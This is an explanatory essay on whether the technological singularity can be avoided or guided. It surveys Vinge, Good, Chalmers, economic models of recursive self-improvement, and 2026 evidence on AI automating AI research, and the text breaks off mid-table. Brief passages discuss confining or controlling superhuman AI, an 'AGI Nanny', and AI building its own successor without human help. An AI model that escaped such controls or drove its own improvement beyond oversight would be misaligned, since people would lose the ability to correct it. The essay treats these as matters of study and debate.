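# Can the Technological Singularity Be Avoided, and Can It Be Guided So That Humanity Survives?

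## Vinge's two questions and what they mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which intelligence greater than human takes over discovery and invention, so that people can no longer foresee the results. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its present form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He then asked whether humanity can avoid this and, if not, whether it can guide events so that it survives.

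Vinge thought the Singularity could not be avoided. He was less sure whether it could be guided so that humanity survives. He argued that people start the process and that some ways of starting it may be less hostile to them than others, but he admitted that nobody may be able to tell which.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
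- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- People and computers work together so closely that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The two computer routes and the human-computer route all depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. His acquaintance Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "within thirty years" for thirty years. So Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That range has about four years left, though the thirty years in Vinge's own prediction ended in 2023.

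By Vinge's own account, the hardware estimate was not very firm. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, a minority held that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which might put the shortfall at a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles at a constant rate, the larger gap takes more than three times as long to close as the smaller one. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was well past the brain's level.

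Vinge expected a rupture because he saw an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such tests at much higher speed would open a similar gap between themselves and people, and part of their work would be to create still more intelligent successors in even less time.

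Vinge distinguished two degrees of superiority. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind that differs in quality. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of its own time without reaching a single human insight. He thought that most speculation pictured the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

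The core idea of the runaway comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

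People who quote the passage often omit that condition. As an article in Gizmodo points out, they also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early. Vinge thought there was no hope of meeting the condition, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is a reason to consider the argument separately from its proponents' predicted dates.

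### Three things called "singularity"

People use the word "singularity" in different senses. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollection of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress getting ever faster, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of superhuman minds. The uses later multiplied enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an AI safety research organisation, sorted them into three schools. For each he gave a modest core claim and a strong one.

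The core claim of *accelerating change* is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict when a given invention will arrive.

The Singularity can mean *a limit to prediction*, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon. All progress so far has come from human brains, and a world with better brains will differ in kind from this one. The strong version holds that predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent as that mind, just as predicting a chess computer's moves requires playing at its level. The future after such minds appear is therefore wholly unpredictable.

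The idea of an *intelligence explosion* starts with a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that in turn improves intelligence. The strong claim adds a threshold borrowed from nuclear fission, that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement sets off an average of *k* others and *k* is below one, the chain dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, which is only two, including the first, when *k* = 0.5. If *k* is above one, the chain grows until it meets a physical limit. Good's reasoning shows that a loop exists, but not whether *k* is above or below one.

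Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support each other, but the strong ones tend to contradict each other. For example, extending today's hardware curve to 2099 means predicting what the second school calls unpredictable and assuming a pace that the third school expects superhuman designers to exceed. Vinge draws on all three schools in his essay. He gets his date from a curve, defines the singularity by the failure of prediction, and takes the mechanism from Good.

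These differences matter a good deal for Vinge's two questions. General acceleration has no single starting point at which anyone could step in. A limit to prediction makes guidance harder to judge, since nobody can check a plan against a future they can't picture. An intelligence explosion has a beginning, which people might be able to prevent or shape. In Vinge's own sense, the Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and human models of the future stop working. It could in principle come without an explosion, through slow work by human engineers.

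More recent writers have also distinguished types of intelligence explosion by what the machines have to improve. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a software explosion needs only better AI programs. An AI-technology explosion needs better chip technology as well, and a full-stack explosion needs AI-driven gains in chip production too. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory, and developers will probably automate it first.

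### Some vocabulary from present-day AI

Vinge wrote before today's methods came to dominate AI. Developers now *train* a system rather than write out most of what it does: a procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical settings inside the model, over many examples or trials, until its outputs score better. *Compute* is the computing work used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute needs chips and electricity, so it is easier for outsiders to measure than ingenuity. A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that builds the most capable models of its time; OpenAI and Anthropic are current examples.

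*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A *superintelligence* is a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, and these intentions can differ. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, define the related idea of AGI safety by human values. They say nearly everyone would agree that a machine which destroys humanity or forcibly reprograms people's brains is a bad outcome. A system that faithfully serves one owner could do what its makers intend and still be unsafe by this definition.

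*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, whether they only help people or do all the work themselves. The degree of automation limits how much development can speed up. If people still do a share *h* of the work and machines do the rest instantly, development can go at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. That limit is twice as fast if people do half the work, and a hundred times as fast if they do one per cent. Sotala and Yampolskiy use similar arithmetic to warn that a period of modest gains may give a false impression of safety.

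### What "avoid" can mean

Vinge's first question runs together three outcomes that have little to do with each other.

The Singularity may never happen, and Vinge considered what that would look like. He mentions arguments against thinking machines by physicist Roger Penrose and philosopher John Searle, and he describes a world in which engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, so hardware levels off in the early 2000s. That world would have very powerful computers, but none that ever became conscious. People would probably see it as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. This could happen without anyone choosing it, and the evidence for or against it comes from engineering, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind.

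People may also prevent the singularity through *prohibition*, a permanent ban on building superintelligence. The relevant evidence concerns incentives and enforcement. Vinge was arguing against this possibility when he called the singularity inevitable. He thought the advantages of automation were so compelling that a ban would only let someone else gain them.

People may instead postpone the singularity. A ban can last until specified conditions are met, and *pacing* slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it. A single clause in a law can determine whether the law prevents the singularity or postpones it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a proposal by Weng and colleagues that considers banning AGI either permanently or until society has found a way to settle conflicts between human and robot values.

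People often use an argument about one of these outcomes against another, to which it rarely applies. If Penrose is right that no computer can think, the biological route remains open, and we still don't know whether bans work. Even if Vinge is right that no ban can last, a treaty that held for twenty years before collapsing would have delayed the event by up to twenty years, though it would have failed to prevent it.

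The writer Bill McKibben offered China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's of firearms in the 1600s as precedents for giving up a technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Neither renunciation was permanent, but both are still examples of delay.

### What "guide" can mean

The second question also has parts. A plan for surviving the Singularity may be about choosing when it comes, what kind of intelligence it brings, which technologies arrive before it, or who controls the result.

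Choosing *when* the Singularity happens overlaps with postponing it, but can also mean hastening it. Good wanted the machine built early. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt have given a different reason for haste. They suggest that it may be safer to develop AGI while tools and hardware are still primitive, because progress will then be slow and gradual.

Choosing *what* covers both Vinge's four routes and the design of a particular machine, such as whether it only answers questions or acts on its own. Vinge put some hope in *intelligence amplification*, which raises human intelligence through biology, brain interfaces or closer work with computers and networks, but he ended up unsure that it was any safer. He thought that locking up a superhuman machine or building rules into it would fail.

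The order in which technologies arrive is a separate question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological progress" for holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. Applied to AI, it means that work on safety should outpace work on capability. But sorting technologies into the two groups is difficult. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's example, better communication networks might let a dangerous AGI reach more machines, or they might be harder to attack.

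The remaining issue is *control*, meaning who holds the most capable systems. This might be one state or company, several rivals, or a great many people. Bostrom calls one extreme a *singleton*, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent threats to its own supremacy.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Making a machine perfectly obedient doesn't determine who gives the orders, and the machine could give overwhelming military or economic power to whoever commands it. Building one safe machine doesn't protect against an unsafe one built elsewhere, a point that Sotala and Yampolskiy say is frequently forgotten. Delay gives researchers time, but they still have to find a safe design.

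Goertzel's proposal for an "AGI Nanny" is a useful test case because it addresses timing, order and control. The Nanny would be a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, equipped with surveillance systems and robots. It would block more advanced AI for a fixed period, then cede control to a more intelligent successor. The plan still requires precisely specified goals that would lead the machine to stop rivals without harming people. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that specifying those goals is clearly easier than specifying the goals of an AGI left free to act.

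The meaning of "survive" is as unsettled as the rest of the question. The best outcome Vinge could imagine was for humans to become their own successors, which not everyone would call survival.

### The range of proposed answers

Sotala and Yampolskiy divide the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI, and constraints built into its design. The table relates their main groups to Vinge's questions and gives the two authors' verdicts.

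| Proposal | Question it addresses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, because AGI is remote or harmless, or because human extinction would not matter | Avoid (it never happens), or neither | Requires more confidence than anyone can justify |
| Integrate AGIs into society through law, trade and shared values | Guide: control | Works only with a gradual transition and with AGIs that are already safe |
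| Regulate research: review boards, safety funding, surveillance | Avoid (postpone); guide: order | Worth supporting, though perhaps infeasible |
| Enhance human abilities, for example by running copies of human minds on computers | Guide: what, order | May buy time; AGIs would probably overtake enhanced humans |
| Give up the technology: outlaw AGI, restrict hardware | Avoid (prevent or postpone) | Not viable |
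| Constrain AGI from outside: confinement, AGIs that police each other | Guide: what, control | Confinement helps with limited systems and fails against superintelligence; mutual policing needs AGIs that are mostly safe |
| Constrain AGI from within: learned human values, human-like design, question-answering only | Guide: what | Learning human values is the most reliable long-run approach, if anyone can make it work |

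The survey, finished in 2014 before large language models existed, describes regulation of AGI as unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat. Its categories still cover most proposals. Its verdicts are much more dated, especially those on regulation and on giving up the technology, because they depend on how hard it is to detect an AGI project and how much governments fear one.

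## Whether the singularity might fail to happen by itself

The Singularity could fail to arrive even if nobody tried to prevent it. Perhaps no one can build a machine with human-level intelligence. If someone can, such machines might still get stuck near the human level, or each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress would fade out.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out these possibilities in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He split Good's argument into separate premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

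### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He has three premises:

1. Barring defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
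3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will exist before too long unless a defeater prevents it. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim is much weaker than Vinge's.

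Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Chalmers accepts that this is possible but thinks the balance of reasons favours the premise.

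The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer, but copying a brain isn't, because a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original. Today's frontier developers use machine learning, so the premise looks stronger than it would if the first AI were likely to be a copied brain.

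The third premise, Good's runaway, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the series. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even an endless series adds only about 21% in total.

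Chalmers has little evidence for proportionality. He points out that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer while an average person invents nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability is fairly small. But we can learn very little from a single inventor about how returns change over fifty generations.

He groups the ways in which the argument could fail into three kinds of obstacle:

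- *Structural obstacles* mean that no ability amplifies itself for long. Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- *Correlation obstacles* mean that the ability which amplifies itself doesn't bring others along with it. Machines might become ever better programmers without becoming much better at science or at making peace.
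- *Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters. Some are situational, like a disaster or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people or machines don't want to create more intelligent successors, or someone actively stops them.

Chalmers thought that if the Singularity fails to happen, the most likely reason is a motivational defeater, meaning that people decide against it, rather than a natural limit. However, he doubted that active prevention could work indefinitely. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

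### How Vinge's signs of failure have fared

Vinge's first sign that the singularity might not happen, hardware levelling off in the early 2000s, hasn't appeared. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3 times a year and that the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010.

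Some of this growth comes from spending, since a company can double its compute by buying twice as many chips even if chips stop improving. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and they rely heavily on outside investment to cover the spending that revenue doesn't. Growth in compute could still level off for lack of electricity, capital or economic growth, but much later than Vinge imagined.

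Vinge's other possibility was that Penrose or Searle is right about thinking machines. Penrose holds that no computer can reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that Penrose still treats the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers might build a device that uses those quantum processes too. Penrose's objection would therefore rule out superhuman intelligence only in ordinary computers.

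Searle argues that even a perfect simulation of a brain need not have a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. If a machine could design better machines than any engineer can, it would change the world just as much whether or not it understood anything, so Good's loop does not depend on computers becoming conscious.

A critic can block the argument completely only by claiming that something non-physical, which nobody can copy, helps run the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence for a form this strong.

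### When improvement feeds on itself

That leaves diminishing returns, which Chalmers considered perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Economists have a standard equation for them. Let *A* be the level of AI software, for example how much a developer can get out of a given amount of compute, and let *R* be research effort. Then, leaving out a constant:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

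The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and is below 1 if, for example, additional researchers often duplicate each other's work.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

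The table shows three cases, with times measured in multiples of the first doubling. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold.

| λ | β | *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less time than the last | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | the same time as the last | 10 | no limit |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% more time than the last | 14 | no limit |

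In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. No physical process can do that, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing, but the thousandfold improvement still arrives, taking a little less than twice as long as in the top row. If *r* is below 1, software alone can't cause an explosion, but people could still reach superintelligence more slowly. Ruling it out altogether would require a limit on machine ability, not just slower progress.

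Ho and Whitfill, of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these intervals include values at which progress would fade. They warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

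In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated how quickly progress would accelerate under the central estimates. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They averaged the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

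Two months later, the same equation gives infinite progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down in the limit and that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

They also give reasons why the true *r* may differ from the estimates. Compute grew very quickly over the period the data cover, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute but fairly small ones at low levels. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including these would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way.

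### Compute, data and time

The equation has no term for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute, so a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from AI systems doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Epoch replied that if ideas and experiments each need the other, an acceleration from software can last only until compute runs short. It added that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly ideas and experiments depend on each other.

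Economists describe that dependence with a number, ρ. When ρ is below zero, no amount of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the case of ρ = −0.2, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and compute have equal weight, the ceiling on the speedup is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ = −0.2, 4 when ρ = −0.5 and about a thousand when ρ = −0.1. A small disagreement about ρ therefore leads to a large one about the outcome. Developers working near a ceiling of 30 would still make a year's progress in about twelve days.

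Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much AI research depends on compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. If small experiments are enough, labour can replace much of the compute and an explosion remains possible. More efficient algorithms alone don't remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in equal proportion.

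Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, which makes the explosion more likely. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. If many of the best ideas work only with more compute, a developer with a fixed supply of chips would eventually run out of improvements. However, researchers may have found such ideas because compute was growing, and would look for different ones if it weren't.

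A lack of data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn by attempting problems and checking whether they succeeded, but feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. A self-improvement loop that advanced quickly on checkable problems but slowly on others would be an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

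Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the "generation time", the time needed to go round the loop, rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never does this, and finds that truly explosive growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the tenth doubling would take about twelve days, but a large training run can now take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much shorter it can get.

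### Two broader objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks defenders of the Singularity wrongly place the burden of proof on skeptics. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), he argues that the idea requires scientifically implausible growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough reason to expect such growth. Research normally gets harder as easy discoveries run out, and a process can go only as fast as its slowest stage. He also points out that enormous increases in hardware power have often brought much smaller gains in what computers can do.

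The estimates of *r* partly weaken Thorstad's case, because they include the growing difficulty of finding ideas and are still mostly above 1, but they don't address his point about bottlenecks. His point about hardware depends on how one measures ability. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, models gain a roughly constant number of points each time developers multiply training compute by a given factor. This looks like the pattern Thorstad describes, but Chalmers had already noted that any runaway growth disappears on a suitably stretched scale. A more useful measure is therefore how much additional research each point makes possible.

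Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around these, which takes much longer. Factories got little benefit from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

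The economy so far fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits AI research less well, because the companies that build AI systems also use them for research and don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to change. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first jobs that machines take over, since it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

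A fast loop inside the companies could still have slow effects outside. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. In a narrow acceleration, machines improve quickly at optimising algorithms and other tasks whose results can be checked. Chan and colleagues admit that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect daily life to change more slowly, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will build a superintelligence.

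### The evidence in 2026

In August 2026, leading AI developers said that the Singularity had arrived, meaning that machines had begun to speed up their own development, as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). This claim is much weaker than Vinge's and is probably true, but the feedback loop it describes could still be too weak to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong this feedback loop is. They asked when AI would keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: how much software improves with more research effort, how much research effort rises with better AI, and how much AI improves with better software. They put the first quantity at 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring AI by Epoch's index. For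 the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive.

They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that its models make them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% a point. At the threshold of 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

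Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably well short of sustaining itself over this period. But the 9% is an average, and they expect the effect of each point to be rising.

Cunningham and colleagues also use their model to link the 15% threshold to budgets. They cite a 2023 estimate of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of a weaker one, which together with the threshold implies that a developer would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. They believe this spending is still small compared with salaries and experiments. That may change. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

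AI developers are quickly handing work over to machines, according to their own figures. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. By August 2026, it says, AI was carrying out 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% six months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also compares the company's models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with about half the time for models from 2025.

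All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI leads, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The figures also measure the share of work machines do, not how much faster research goes. Even if machines did their 26% of the work instantly, development would go at most 1.35 times as fast.

Other measures of productivity vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. An earlier METR study, from 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

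AI systems also do better on some kinds of research than on others. They often beat human experts given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they fail at many complex debugging problems. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people.

METR tested whether AI models could improve on people's work in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that people had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, with each one-per-cent gain taking roughly sixteen hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to beat a record from late in the contest, and they made little further improvement.

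Such results suggest that AI research may speed up in spurts. Suppose that training has two stages that use equal compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that stage's compute to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. The spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve the other stage.

Davidson and other economists have found that hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an explosion if machines take over the remaining research in both software and hardware quickly enough. Better AI also brings in more money to buy chips, and this slower hardware loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not.

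Two METR researchers who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* added a note listing the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out (METR, 2026). They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI has not yet made research productive enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

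Forecasts differ just as much. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines software and hardware, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. The study's forecasts and Clark's could both prove accurate, since an AI that can build its successor alone might at first do it no faster than people do now.

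## The argument that whatever can be built will be built

Even if nothing in nature prevents superhuman intelligence, people could decide not to build it. Chalmers thought this was the most likely reason the Singularity might never happen. Vinge thought no such decision could last, and wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world was terrified of it.

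Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, recently repeated the idea in a post called "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago reads the post as advice to join a development that can't be stopped, and replies that people can still choose which technologies to advance. On a Carnegie Council podcast, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, likewise argued that technology reflects deliberate human decisions. Vinge could agree with that, since his claim is about what people will decide when they compete with each other.

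### The argument in steps

Vinge states his case in a few lines and leaves part of it unsaid. Written out in full, it has four premises:

- Every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic.
- Many people, companies and states can pursue these advances.
- A ban binds only those who obey it, so it hands the advantage to somebody else.
- No authority can make everyone obey for ever.

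So someone will make each advance, including the one that produces superhuman intelligence.

Vinge only implies the last premise, but his argument depends on it, because a sufficiently powerful world government could enforce a ban. His argument also depends on there being many possible builders. If only two states could build the machine and each could watch the other, a deal between them might be enough to stop it from being built.

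The advantage premise applies to every advance in automation, so Vinge's argument doesn't require anyone to want a Singularity. One company automates its programming, a rival automates its research, and each step pays for itself. A law that forbids only the final step leaves all the earlier ones legal, and they make the final step shorter.

The argument's weak point is that people act on an advantage only if it outweighs the expense, the danger and the likely punishment. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that people who worry about AI often overlook this. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she suspects them of treating any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited. She gives penicillin as an example of how weak such forces can be. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a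 year. Although there was no ban, nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

### Bostrom's two contributions

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more general version of Vinge's claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" will be obtained. A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow.

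Bostrom argues, without relying on competition, that as instruments and scientific understanding improve, a neglected line of research becomes so easy that very little effort is enough, or people reach the same capability another way. Funding therefore affects when a capability arrives but not whether it does. This mainly supports Vinge's premise about the number of builders, because more people can do a task as it gets easier. It also suggests that banning one method wouldn't be enough, since biologists could still try to raise human intelligence if governments outlawed superhuman computers.

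Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so hard to achieve that even endless effort would fail. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence could be an example of the second. Citing the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail therefore assumes the conclusion.

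Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it. They can build most inventions and then refrain from using them, as a state does when it keeps its bombs in storage. Restraint may be harder with a superintelligence, which could begin to act as soon as its makers switch it on.

The other idea comes from his 2019 paper on inventions that could destroy civilisation. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, defines the "semi-anarchic default condition" as a world order with three features:

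- *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
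- *Diverse motivations.* There are a great many actors, both individuals and states, with the usual wide range of human motives. Many of them largely pursue their own interests as they see them, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Where policing is weak, a small group can break the law before anyone stops it, which supports the premise that a ban restrains only those who choose to obey it. Weak global governance supports the premise that no one can impose a ban on everyone. People's varied motives make it more likely that at least one capable builder will try. These conditions do not show that building the technology brings an advantage.

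Bostrom also calls the condition a "default", meaning that civilisation could leave it. His proposed way out, much stronger surveillance and global governance, has large problems. But if civilisation can leave the condition, his argument supports Vinge's last premise only for the world as it is now, and Vinge needs that premise to hold for ever.

### How restraint has fared

Past attempts at restraint give some idea of how much each premise matters. The table compares six technologies that people have tried to prevent, limit or delay.

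| Technology | Advantage to the builder | Who could build it | How visible the work is | How long restraint has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | States that can make plutonium or highly enriched uranium | High for large plants and test explosions | Failed to prevent the first bombs; no use in war since 1945 |
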